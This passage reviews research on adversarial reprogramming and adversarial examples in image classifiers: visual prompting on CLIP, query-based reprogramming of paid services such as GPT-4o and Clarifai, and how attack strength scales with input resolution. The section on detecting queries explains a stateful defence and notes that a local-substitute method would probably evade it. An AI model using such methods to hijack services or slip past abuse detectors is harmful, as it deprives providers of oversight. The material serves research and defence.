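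These small perturbations thus scale with d in much the same way at any width, while the length of Englert and Lazić's program also depends on width. In the example with k = √d, the program is 9 per cent as long as the image and about 36 times as long as a typical adversarial perturbation. It needs the extra length to control hundreds of separate thresholds.

One fixed pattern can also fool a random network on many inputs. Bubeck and colleagues note that their ReLU proof still works if the attacker moves the image along the sum of all the vectors a_jw_j, which doesn't depend on the image. About half of the units are on for any given image, and each of them shifts the output in the same direction.

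### Deeper networks

Depth complicates both adversarial attacks and reprogramming. In Bartlett and colleagues' theorem, the constant in front of 1/√d grows exponentially with the number of layers. They also proved that some very deep random ReLU networks compute an almost constant function and so have no adversarial examples. Reprogramming these networks would fail too, because their output barely depends on the input. The networks they studied have no normalisation layers. Such layers subtract what different images have in common, so they may preserve the differences that a program needs.

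Theoretical work on reprogramming since 2022 doesn't appear to have extended Englert and Lazić's construction to deeper networks. This is difficult because a program can set the thresholds of the first layer directly but affects later units only through the earlier ones, so the user can no longer solve a single linear equation for all the units.

Ye and colleagues cover ReLU networks with any fixed number L of hidden layers. Their bound on the number of labelled examples contains the program size multiplied by L + 1, so the guarantee weakens with depth. They split the error that remains even with the best program into two parts. One comes from differences between the new classes that the network's labels fail to preserve, and the other comes from restrictions on the label mapping. A user can use this split to see where a failed program went wrong, but not to determine whether a deep random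 network has a good program.

Chung and colleagues criticise earlier theories, including that of Englert and Lazić, for restrictive assumptions and rough approximations. Their own eigenvalue theory applies to very wide networks, the opposite case to k ≤ d. Its bound is useful only if there are at least as many trainable parameters as training examples, so the guarantee again depends on the size of the program and label mapping. The theory also doesn't establish how large the smallest eigenvalue is in a deep network with random weights.

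## Programs for current image models, with and without access to the weights

Researchers now train programs mostly to adapt large frozen models to their own tasks, which they call visual prompting or visual reprogramming. In *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) used it on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP turns an image and a text into two vectors and scores the match by the cosine of the angle between them. To classify images, the user writes a text for each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose text scores highest. The texts serve as a label mapping, so CLIP can attempt a new task without any program.

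Across twelve datasets, CLIP's accuracy averaged 54.2 per cent with texts alone and 78.2 per cent with a program added. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the features just before the model's output, averaged 83.1 per cent. Three ordinary classifiers with arbitrary label mappings averaged 26 to 33 per cent with programs and about 72 per cent with linear probes.

The gains on CLIP varied widely between datasets. A program raised accuracy on house numbers from 5.1 to 88.4 per cent and on EuroSAT satellite images from 40.0 to 96.4 per cent, but lowered it by about one percentage point on food and pet breeds. Bahng and colleagues found that programs tended to help most when the new images were unlike ImageNet photographs and similar to one another.

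### From a large frame to a thin border

The layout has changed since 2018. Elsayed and colleagues put a small image inside a large frame, which works only if the new images are smaller than the model's input. Bahng and colleagues instead resized every image to the full 224 by 224 pixels and added the program on top of its outermost 30 pixels. A border p pixels wide on an image of height H and width W with C colour channels has

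2Cp(H + W − 2p)

values, which comes to 69,840 here, or 46 per cent of the input.

A more recent layout resizes the image to 192 by 192 pixels and surrounds it with a 16-pixel border. The border has 224² − 192² = 13,312 pixels, or 39,936 trained values. For a 32 by 32 photograph, the new layout cuts the program to about a quarter of its old size and gives the photograph 36 times as many pixels.

Giving the image more space improves accuracy considerably. When Li and colleagues left the program untrained and fitted only the label mapping of a ResNet-18, moving from the old layout to the new one raised average accuracy over twelve datasets from 54.7 to 68.6 per cent. Accuracy rose from 60.7 to 86.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 47.2 to 79.0 per cent on traffic signs. Enlarging a photograph brings objects closer to the size they had in the model's training images, though it adds no detail. On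 these tasks, filling a large input with the image helped more than leaving the space to the program.

Tests of border width also suggest that a larger program doesn't always work better. On EuroSAT, Bahng and colleagues found that a one-pixel program already raised accuracy by 3 points. Accuracy rose with program size up to about 70,000 values, which is a 30-pixel border, and then fell. The fall could come from overfitting or from wider borders covering more of the picture. In Zheng and colleagues' test, where the frame never covered the digit, the largest frame always did best.

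*Model Reprogramming Outperforms Fine-tuning on Out-of-distribution Data in Text-Image Encoders* (2024) varied the border from 30 to 140 pixels and found different patterns for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It suggests that CIFAR-10's low-resolution photographs need a more extensive program. Resolution here is a property of the new images, not the model, and neither test of border width changed the model's input dimension.

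### Several programs for one task

A single program may not suit every class. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts*, gave CLIP several descriptions of each class and found that one program strengthened some matches between image and description while weakening others. For a picture of an artichoke flower, it strengthened the match with a description of petal colour and weakened the match with a description of the stem and leaves.

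To remedy this, they asked a language model for three aspects that distinguish the classes, had it describe every class in terms of each aspect, and trained a separate program for each set of descriptions. They then weighted each description by how often it ranked among the three closest to the training images of its class. The table gives accuracies in per cent for one version of CLIP (ViT-B/16) with 16 training images per class.

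| Program | Average of 11 datasets | EuroSAT | Pet breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with descriptions by aspect | 67.0 | 45.9 | 91.3 |
| One, laid over the image | 74.4 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| One, as a border | 76.5 | 93.4 | 92.7 |
| One, with richer class descriptions | 78.5 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| Three, one for each aspect | 80.1 | 93.9 | 93.1 |

With the descriptions held fixed, the three programs added 13 points on average. Two satellite datasets account for half of that gain. Adding programs without dividing up the descriptions sometimes lowered accuracy, so more trained values weren't enough by themselves. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting.

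### How much the label mapping does

Li and colleagues approached the problem from the output side. Their method, You Only Reprogram Once (YORO), runs each training image through the frozen model a single time and records z, the list of output scores. For each new class c, it computes the average list μ_c and the class's share π_c of the training images. It also computes a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the scores vary among images of the same class. The score of class c for a new image is then

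z·Σ⁻¹μ_c − ½ μ_c·Σ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c.

This is linear discriminant analysis, which dates from 1936. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to unreliable scores. For example, if the "daisy" score varies widely among photographs of the same flower, a difference in that score has little effect on the classification.

With few training images, the estimate of Σ is noisy. YORO therefore replaces it with

(1 − ρ)Σ + ρ(tr Σ / k)I,

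where k is the number of scores, tr Σ is the sum of their variances, I is the identity matrix and held-out images determine ρ. On CLIP with 16 images per class, this correction raised average accuracy from 72.7 to 77.2 per cent. Fitting the mapping is also fast. On 102 kinds of flower, YORO took 17 seconds and reached 94.0 per cent, while the most accurate of the methods that train programs took 6,562 seconds and reached 91.8.

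Li and colleagues' headline comparison for ResNet-18 exaggerates YORO's advantage over trained programs, because only YORO used the new layout. The next table gives accuracies in per cent, all measured with the old layout.

| Label mapping | Program | Average of 12 datasets | Flowers | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, one label per class | Trained | 27.2 | 11.0 | 73.5 |
| By frequency, one label per class | Trained | 37.2 | 20.0 | 73.1 |
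| Weighted by the model's top predictions | Trained | 46.7 | 50.1 | 74.2 |
| Learned linear mapping | Trained | 56.3 | 76.7 | 82.1 |
| YORO | Untrained | 54.7 | 80.1 | 50.8 |

Changing only the mapping doubled the average accuracy of trained programs, and a good mapping with an untrained program came within two points of the best trained program. For flowers, the mapping accounts for nearly all of the accuracy. The trained program mattered more for house numbers, where one with random labels beat the best mapping without a trained program by 23 points.

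In another comparison, both methods overlaid the program on an image that filled the whole input. YORO averaged 69.1 per cent, against 60.8 for trained programs with a learned linear mapping. The overlaid program starts at zero, so YORO's score comes from a linear classifier applied to ResNet-18's ordinary outputs, with no program. The trained version could in principle have matched this by leaving its program at zero, so its lower score must come from the training. Li and colleagues show a case in which the training loss kept falling while accuracy on held-out images did not improve.

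Training the program for 20 rounds after fitting the mapping raised average accuracy only from 68.6 to 69.3 per cent with a border and from 69.1 to 71.9 with an overlay. House numbers again stood out, with accuracy under a frozen mapping rising from 72.3 to 76.0 per cent with a border and from 60.6 to 83.4 with an overlay.

A good mapping can even do as well as several trained programs. Cai and colleagues' programs scored 80.1 per cent, 13 points more than fixed text descriptions alone. YORO, which has no trained program, scored 81.2 per cent on the same datasets and version of CLIP. An experiment that used such a rich mapping could easily miss an effect of input dimension on programs. Tasks like recognising house numbers, or tasks with arbitrary labels, would make a better test.

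Arbitrary labels also show what a program can't do. Bahng and colleagues reprogrammed a ResNet-50 to tell cats from dogs. Accuracy was 100 per cent when a dog label stood for dogs, but 62.5 per cent when they swapped the two labels. Even with tens of thousands of values, the program couldn't reliably reverse a distinction the network had learned. Englert and Lazić proved a similar limit for a far simpler network.

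### Words as image patches

Input size can also limit how much of the new task's data fits in the image. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming*, used ImageNet classifiers to classify text and DNA sequences. Their program is a table with one learned square patch for each word or DNA base. The user looks up the patches for a sequence and lays them side by side to form an image. The table stays fixed, but unlike a border, the resulting pattern depends on the sequence.

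Neekhara and colleagues used images of 384 by 384 pixels and encoded each word as a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. One image therefore holds (384/16)² = 576 words, and they cut off anything longer. With patches of this size, the capacity grows in proportion to the input dimension d. A 224 by 224 image would hold only 196 words, too few for the average film review in one of their datasets, which has 247.

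Short sequences worked better with larger patches, so the researchers chose the largest patch size, in multiples of 16 pixels, that still left room for the longest sequence. Each base in a 60-base sequence gets a 48 by 48 patch with 6,912 values, while each base in a 500-base sequence gets only 768 values. A larger input could help by fitting in more of the sequence or by giving each element more space. The experiments don't measure either effect, because all the images were the same size.

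The DNA results are more informative than the film review results, because word counts alone are enough to judge most reviews correctly. A reprogrammed ResNet-50 scored 85.6 per cent on film reviews, while a classifier based on word counts scored 88.5. On the 60-base DNA task, finding the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches, a reprogrammed vision transformer scored 95.3 per cent. A classifier that counted short runs of bases scored 72.2, and the best network trained from scratch scored 93.3. On the 500-base task, the transformer scored 82.6 per cent, compared with 86.8 for training from scratch.

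### The cost of a large program when the weights are hidden

A company that sells access to a model usually keeps the weights to itself and returns only the model's answers. Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, showed that a user can train a program from those answers. The user changes the program parameters W slightly in a random direction and observes how the loss f changes. With q random directions U_j of length 1 and a small step β, the estimated gradient is

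(d/q) × the sum over j of U_j × [f(W + βU_j) − f(W)]/β.

Each training image takes q + 1 queries per update.

This estimate gets worse as the program gets larger. Each direction gives the slope of the loss along one line, and if the program has p adjustable values, a random line captures on average 1/p of the gradient's squared length. Scaling the estimate up to compensate also scales up the noise. With q directions, the squared length of the error is about p/q times that of the true gradient, so keeping the relative error fixed takes a number of queries proportional to p. Someone who has the weights gets the exact gradient from a single backward pass, whatever p is.

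Tsai and colleagues placed 200 by 200 images derived from brain scans in a 299 by 299 frame, which left 148,203 values for the program. With q = 25, the error in the gradient estimate would be about 77 times as long as the gradient itself. For a 16-pixel border on a 224 by 224 image, it would be about 40 times as long. Doubling the widths of the model's input, the image and the border would quadruple both the program size and the number of queries needed. A larger program is therefore at a disadvantage without access to the weights, although it has an advantage when they are available.

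The noise partly cancels over many updates. In diagnosing autism from the brain images, a ResNet-50 reached 70.3 per cent with estimated gradients and 73.0 with exact ones. In recognising seven types of skin lesion, it reached 81.7 and 82.1. But the gap can be much larger. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* applied the method to an ImageNet vision transformer on ten datasets, one of which has 397 classes. The average was 20.4 per cent with estimated gradients and 56.8 with exact ones. No experiment here varied program size under a fixed number of queries, so only the formula supports the proportionality.

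Tsai and colleagues also reprogrammed commercial services. A traffic-sign classifier built with Microsoft's tools diagnosed autism with 48.2 per cent accuracy after 1,860 queries and 67.8 per cent after 10,230, which cost about 20 dollars. Those 10,230 queries made one pass through the 930 training images, at 11 queries per image. With only 104 test images, the standard error is nearly 5 points, so the final accuracy is better than guessing but not precise.

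The approach has performed poorly on newer models. The table shows percentage accuracy on EuroSAT with 16 training images per class, and the total cost in US dollars where there was a charge. BlackVIP is another query-based method, which trains a small network to produce a different program for each image. LLaVA and GPT-4o answer questions about images, and Clarifai sells image classification.

| Model | No program | Tsai and colleagues' method | BlackVIP | Local substitute | Exact gradients |
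|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 40.1 | 34.1 | 39.4 | 73.1 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 59.4 (14.6) | 59.1 (72.2) | 60.1 (101.0) | 87.2 (0.3) | Not possible |
| Clarifai | Not applicable | 68.1 (48.1) | 72.1 (67.3) | 83.2 (0.2) | Not possible |

The last column shows that exact gradients found a good program for LLaVA, so one exists and the search through queries missed it. Nobody outside OpenAI can make the same check on GPT-4o. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* suggests that GPT-4o hardly reacts to the small input changes that the gradient estimates depend on.

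That paper's own method, the local substitute, sends each training image to the service once and trains a linear layer on top of a freely available network to imitate the answers. It then trains a program on this local network with exact gradients. Over ten datasets, with CLIP used as the service, this took about 20,000 calls and 3.7 hours, compared with 613 million calls and 186 hours for Tsai and colleagues' method. The local substitute averaged 65.4 per cent accuracy and Tsai and colleagues' method averaged 61.4, both well below the 74.4 per cent achieved with exact gradients on CLIP itself.

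The substitute avoids the problem of dimension by no longer reprogramming the service. Once training ends, the local network does all the classifying, so a spammer who wanted someone else to pay for the computation would gain nothing from this method. Much of the accuracy also comes from the local network. In a test on EuroSAT with CLIP as the service, a program for the local network reached 70.6 per cent without the service's answers and 85.7 per cent with them.

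### Detecting the queries

Gradient estimation requires many near-identical queries, which a service can detect. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* describes a defence that compresses each incoming image to 256 numbers and compares it with the account's earlier queries. If the average distance to the 50 nearest earlier queries is below a threshold, the service blocks the account. The threshold is set so that a random stream of ordinary images would trigger a block 0.1 per cent of the time.

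In the tests, reprogramming AlexNet or ResNet-50 for two medical tasks took between 43,680 and 134,400 queries. The detector can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries, and it raised 83 to 97 per cent of that maximum. In the longest attack on AlexNet, it raised 2,266 alarms, each of which would have forced the attacker to open a new account.

An attacker can use fewer queries by first training the program on another network whose weights are public. A program moved from ResNet-50 to AlexNet reached 78.7 per cent on skin lesions after 4,680 further queries, compared with 79.7 per cent after 51,480 queries without the earlier training. The detector still raised 78 alarms. The tests gave the detector unlimited memory and didn't include attackers who knew about it and tried to make their queries look different.

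The local substitute would probably escape this defence, because it sends each training image only once and without a program. For the ten classes of EuroSAT, it sends 160 different images.

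## The same photographs at four resolutions

None of the reprogramming experiments so far varied the input size of otherwise similar networks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did this for adversarial examples in June 2026, by scaling the same pictures to four resolutions and training separate networks at each. They also wanted to test a geometric theory that adversarial examples become unavoidable for any network as the input dimension d grows.

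### Concentration of measure

The theory rests on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all of the volume lies close to any region that fills half of it. The squared coordinates of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions add up to 1, so each coordinate, including height above the equator, has a typical size of 1/√d. In three dimensions, the southern hemisphere and a band reaching 0.01 above the equator together cover 50.5 per cent of the surface. The same region covers about 71 per cent in 3,072 dimensions and more than 99.99 per cent in 150,528 dimensions.

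No region that covers at least half of the sphere grows less than a hemisphere does when one adds all the points within a given distance of it. So if a classifier assigns half of the sphere to one class, nearly every point in the other half is a short distance from that class, however intricate the boundary.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a task on this geometry in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, often cited as "Adversarial Spheres". The network had to classify points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Yet a gradient search confined to the inner sphere found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from a random start. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere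 were 1.25 apart.

They proved that if a classifier gets a fraction p of the inner sphere right, the average distance to its nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p)/√d,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With one error in ten million points, this is 0.23 for d = 500, so errors at a distance of 0.18 don't require any unusual flaw in the network. For d = 150,528, the same error rate would allow only 0.013.

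Real images leave much more room for improvement. For MNIST digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1 per cent of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so the geometry of the digits would allow errors to be about five times farther away.

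### A bound for every classifier

Images lie in a cube, with each pixel value between 0 and 1, and Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result there. Suppose that the probability density of a class never exceeds U, and that the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class. A random image of the class is then either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an l2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

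1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

This is the version that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give, after correcting a factor of 2 in the exponent of the published theorem.

The proof starts from the other classes, which fill at least half of the cube. These classes and all the points within ε of them cover everything except a volume of at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε). Only images in that remaining volume are safe. Because the density is at most U, the probability that an image of the class lies there is at most U times the volume.

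If γ is the MSE of the perturbation, then ε² = dγ and the exponent becomes −πdγ. For a fixed MSE, the guarantee therefore strengthens exponentially as d grows. With γ = 0.0001, a typical change of about 2.5 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, and U = 1, at least 89 per cent of images are vulnerable for d = 3,072. For d = 150,528, at least all but about one in 10²² are vulnerable.

If the limit applies to each value separately, the theorem gives the same formula with ε as the limit per value, so the guarantee no longer improves with d. With ε = 8/255, the formula is negative even for U = 1 and therefore guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues show that some regions of the cube do grow this slowly, which means the result isn't just a weakness of their proof.

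If an attacker may change only k values, but by any amount, the probability of success is at least 1 − 2U × e^(−k²/d). With U = 1 and d = 150,528, changing 1,000 values (0.7 per cent of the total) is enough for 99.7 per cent of images. At d = 3,072, the same guarantee requires changing 143 values, or 4.7 per cent.

All of these figures use U = 1, which holds only for images of pure noise. Real classes are far less spread out, and U may grow with d quickly enough to cancel the exponential. To show this, Shafahi and colleagues made MNIST digits b times as wide by copying pixels, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did with CIFAR-10. They proved that the l2 distance at which every possible classifier becomes vulnerable is then exactly b times as long, which leaves the MSE unchanged. The l2 distance needed to fool adversarially trained networks doubled as predicted when the digits went from 28 to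 56 pixels per side, and again from 56 to 112. Ordinary networks became far easier to fool as the digits grew, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to the training.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56-by-56-pixel images of digits, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The photographs were much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. The researchers conclude that differences in robustness between datasets come largely from the complexity of the images, not their dimension.

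### How classes can escape the bound

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) worked out what kind of data allows a robust classifier. They call a class "concentrated" if almost all of its images lie in a region of volume at most Ce^(−ad), for some constant C and rate a. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such a class "localised", which avoids confusion with concentration of measure.

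If a classifier resists perturbations of length a on almost all images, at least one class must be localised with rate a. Almost all of that class's images must lie more than a from the boundary of the region that the classifier assigns to the class. In high dimensions, most of a region's volume is close to its boundary, so these images are confined to a very small fraction of the region's volume. In 3,072 dimensions, for example, reducing the radius of a ball by 1 per cent leaves about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume.

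Localisation alone doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues proved that robustness is possible if the small regions are also more than 2a apart, except for a slight overlap. The classifier can then assign each class its region plus a margin of width a.

The bound doesn't apply to one of their examples, whatever the dimension of the sphere. Class 1 fills a cap of radius 0.1 around a point P, and the distance of its members from P is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues doesn't cover this case because the density of class 1 has no upper limit near P. A classifier that separates the classes along the edge of the cap is quite robust, because a step of length 0.01 can move only a tenth of class 1 across the edge and almost none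 of class 2, most of which lies far from the cap.

The two theorems are compatible because one assumes that classes are spread out and the other assumes they aren't. Which one applies to photographs depends on how much of the cube they fill. Pal and colleagues infer from the robustness of human vision that natural images are probably localised, but they haven't measured this. Their theorem shows only that a robust classifier exists, and training may not find it.

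### How much of the cube photographs fill

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localisation on three datasets. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes. Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of dishes in 30 classes. ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures made by ten AI image generators, and the task is to name the generator. The originals were large enough to shrink to every size in the study, so the larger versions contain real detail, unlike digits enlarged by copying pixels.

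For each class, they fitted a box around all of its images. They aligned the box with the class's principal components, which are the directions in which its images vary most, then second most, and so on. If the box has volume V, the rate of localisation is

λ = −ln(V)/d,

so that V = e^(−λd). A box in d dimensions has zero volume unless there are more than d images. The researchers therefore used small sizes and created at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering the originals. The table gives the average λ over the classes for each width in pixels.

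| Dataset | 32 | 48 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

Since λ itself rises with d, the volume falls even faster than exponentially. A density confined to volume V must reach at least 1/V somewhere, so U is at least e^(λd). The guaranteed probability of an adversarial example is then no better than

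1 − e^(d(λ − πγ)) / (2π√(dγ)).

For Food-30 at 64 pixels, d is 12,288 and λ is 1.53. An attack on the most robust network needed an MSE of 0.000316 to succeed on 90 per cent of images, which makes πγ about 0.001. The exponent is therefore 12,288 × (1.53 − 0.001), or about 18,790, and the formula gives roughly −10⁸¹⁵⁸. The theorem guarantees nothing in this case, because a probability is never below zero. To make the exponent negative, γ would have to exceed 1.53/π = 0.49, which means a typical change of 70 per cent of the full pixel range.

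The estimates of λ are probably too high, especially for the largest images. At 96 pixels, each box in 27,648 dimensions encloses about 30,000 images of Food-30, all variants of only 500 photographs. With so few images per dimension, the box is likely to be far too thin in many directions, so new photographs of the same class would fall outside it. Some of the rise in λ with image size may therefore come from the method. But the conclusion about the bound doesn't depend on precise values, because any λ well above 0.001 would make the bound uninformative.

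The classes must also be far enough apart, but the researchers consider this intractable to test for real images. At 96 pixels, the box around the whole Food-30 dataset has a λ of 1.86, compared with an average of 2.27 for single classes. Most of the localisation thus comes from properties that all the photographs share, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels, and these don't help to separate the classes.

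### Attacks at four sizes

With the theory inconclusive, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked real networks. They used images 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels wide, which have between 12,288 and 480,000 values. Three of their four architectures were convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet: MobileNetV3-Small, EfficientNetV2-Small and ResNet-50. The fourth was a frozen CLIP image encoder with a small trainable classifier on top.

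They prepared each architecture in four ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of every input, and a denoising network that cleans every input. Four architectures, four preparations, four image sizes and three datasets make 192 networks.

For each correctly classified image, the attack followed the gradient in small steps until the label changed, which gave an estimate of the smallest MSE that fools the network. The table shows the MSE needed for 90 per cent success on Food-30, in millionths, and how many times smaller it was at 400 pixels than at 64.

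| Network | Training | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | Ordinary | 12.5 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 28 |
| EfficientNet | Ordinary | 11.5 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 0.85 | 14 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 13.5 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 7.8 |
| CLIP | Ordinary | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 6.5 |
| MobileNet | Adversarial | 47.1 | 17.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 14 |
| EfficientNet | Adversarial | 39.0 | 17.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 13 |
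| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 | 5.6 |
| CLIP | Adversarial | 6.6 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 4.9 |

The required MSE fell at every increase in size, including for the eight Food-30 networks with JPEG compression or denoising. For the most robust network at each size, it fell about 6-fold from 64 to 400 pixels on Food-30, 15-fold on VegSeed and over 20-fold on ResynthDB. The last two figures partly reflect a change in which network was most robust. On ResynthDB, for example, it was an adversarially trained MobileNet at 64 pixels but CLIP with JPEG compression at 400.

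ResynthDB also had two exceptions to the trend, both for MobileNet. With JPEG compression, the required MSE rose slightly, from 18.3 millionths at 64 pixels to 19.9 millionths at 128 pixels. With ordinary training, it was 0.081 millionths at both 256 and 400 pixels.

Some of these perturbations are too small to survive in an ordinary image file. Rounding pixel values to whole steps on the 0 to 255 scale causes an MSE of about 1.3 millionths by itself, which is more than several of the figures in the table. An attacker who has to submit such a file would need larger changes, so these networks are harder to fool in practice than the figures suggest. The perturbations for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 are well above this rounding error at every size.

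Networks for larger images were usually more accurate before any attack, and they could still classify more images correctly under very weak attacks, but this advantage disappeared as the attack got stronger. *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports the same pattern for defended ImageNet classifiers at 56, 112 and 224 pixels. Those with larger inputs did better against weak attacks, but their accuracy dropped faster as attacks were allowed to change each pixel more.

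This trade-off also helps explain why Singh and colleagues found higher robust accuracy on larger test images. With a limit of 4/255 per value, the robust accuracy of their large ConvNeXt rose from 56.1 per cent at 224 pixels to 57.3 at 256. When they doubled the limit to 8/255, its robust accuracy fell from 30.4 per cent at 224 pixels to 27.9 at 320, even though its accuracy without an attack was higher at 320.

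### Mean squared error and Euclidean length

Whether the larger networks are easier to fool depends on the measure. The figures below are for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on Food-30 at 90 per cent success, with the MSE converted into other units.

| Width in pixels | Input values (d) | MSE | Typical change per value (steps out of 255) | l2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 0.000316 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
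| 128 | 49,152 | 0.000149 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 0.0000865 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 0.0000568 | 1.9 | 5.2 |

The MSE fell 5.6-fold while the l2 length rose 2.6-fold. The network is therefore easier to attack at 400 pixels under a fixed limit per pixel, because each value needs to change less than half as much. It is harder to attack under a fixed l2 limit, since a perturbation of length 3 would fool it on more than 90 per cent of the small images but fewer than 90 per cent of the large ones.

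MSE is probably the better guide to whether a person would notice the change, because viewers see the two images at a similar size and a given amount of noise per pixel looks about the same in both. It's also closer to the limits researchers place on programs, which usually apply to each value. But l2 length measures how far the image is from the network's decision boundary, and for this network that distance grew with d.

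If only the ratio of the perturbation to the image mattered, as with enlarged digits, going from 64 to 400 pixels would leave the MSE unchanged and increase the l2 length 6.25-fold. If the l2 length stayed the same, as in the √d law for gradients, the MSE would fall 39-fold. The result for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 lies between these two predictions. MobileNet with ordinary training is close to the constant-length prediction, with an l2 length of 0.39 at 64 pixels and 0.46 at 400.

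On ResynthDB, some networks became easier to fool by both measures. For seven of the sixteen, all MobileNets or ResNets, the MSE fell more than 39-fold. The largest fall was for the adversarially trained MobileNet, where the l2 length needed dropped from 0.93 to 0.32. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that dimension matters more when a task depends on weak cues. The traces that distinguish one image generator from another may be faint, fine patterns that shrinking the image removes. A network given 400-pixel images can rely on these patterns, and an attacker can erase or imitate them with very small changes.

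### Choosing the wrong answer

A targeted attack has to reach one particular class, which may fill only a small part of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that the additional MSE becomes negligible as d grows, if the class densities stay bounded and every class fills at least a fixed share V₀ of the cube.

Their proof expands the target region in two steps. The first step has a length of

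ε₀ = √(ln(1/V₀)/π),

and makes the region fill at least half of the cube. If it didn't, the points outside would fill more than half, and expanding those by ε₀ would cover all but a volume smaller than V₀. That is impossible, because this expansion can't reach the original target region, which has a volume of at least V₀. The second step, of length ε, then covers nearly the whole cube, just as in an untargeted attack.

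A targeted attack therefore needs a length of about ε + ε₀ instead of ε. For a fixed MSE, ε grows as √d while ε₀ stays the same, so the ratio of the two MSEs,

(1 + ε₀/ε)²,

approaches 1. With 30 classes of equal volume, ε₀ is 1.04 for any d.

The measured ratios of targeted to untargeted MSE, again for 90 per cent success against the most robust networks, mostly fell as images grew.

| Dataset | Targets | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
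|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30 | Average | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| Food-30 | Hardest class | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| VegSeed | Average | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| VegSeed | Hardest class | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
| ResynthDB | Average | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
| ResynthDB | Hardest class | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |

Choosing the answer thus required a few times as much MSE, and the researchers found no pair of original and target classes that made the attack practically impossible. But only the Food-30 average fell at every step, and on ResynthDB the ratio was higher at 400 pixels than at 64. The researchers attribute most of the irregularities to numerical fluctuations in very small perturbations. On ResynthDB, the change of network may also have contributed, since the 400-pixel figures come from CLIP and the others from convolutional networks.

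Even the regular decline on Food-30 doesn't follow the theorem closely. For the l2 lengths measured in the untargeted attacks, the formula gives a ratio of 2.3 at 64 pixels and 1.4 at 400, but the experiment gave 3.56 and 2.63. The extra length is a constant 1.04 in the theorem, but in the experiment it rose from 1.7 at 64 pixels to 3.2 at 400. The ratio fell only because the untargeted length grew by a larger factor than the targeted one.

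A poor fit is unsurprising because real photographs violate the assumption of bounded densities. The assumption about V₀ is doubtful too. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that an accurate classifier must give each class a substantial share of the cube, but photographs fill almost none of it. A network could therefore classify all of them correctly and still assign nearly all the remaining volume, which is mostly noise, to a few classes.

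### Model input or attacker's input

For the convolutional networks, a higher resolution increased both the model's input dimension and the number of values the attacker could change. CLIP makes it possible to separate the two because it resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels. Its d stayed at 150,528 throughout, yet the MSE needed to fool it on Food-30 fell 6.5-fold with ordinary training, so a larger model input can't have caused the fall.

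The likely cause is the number of values the attacker controls, assuming the attack changes the image before CLIP resizes it. At 64 pixels, the attacker has 12,288 values, and any pattern made from them becomes smooth when the image is enlarged. At 256 pixels, the attacker can produce nearly any pattern CLIP can receive. The 1.8-fold fall between 256 and 400 pixels needs another explanation, since CLIP receives no finer patterns at 400. The photographs also contain more detail at higher resolutions, and the classifier on top of CLIP learned from different versions of them, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the number of values.

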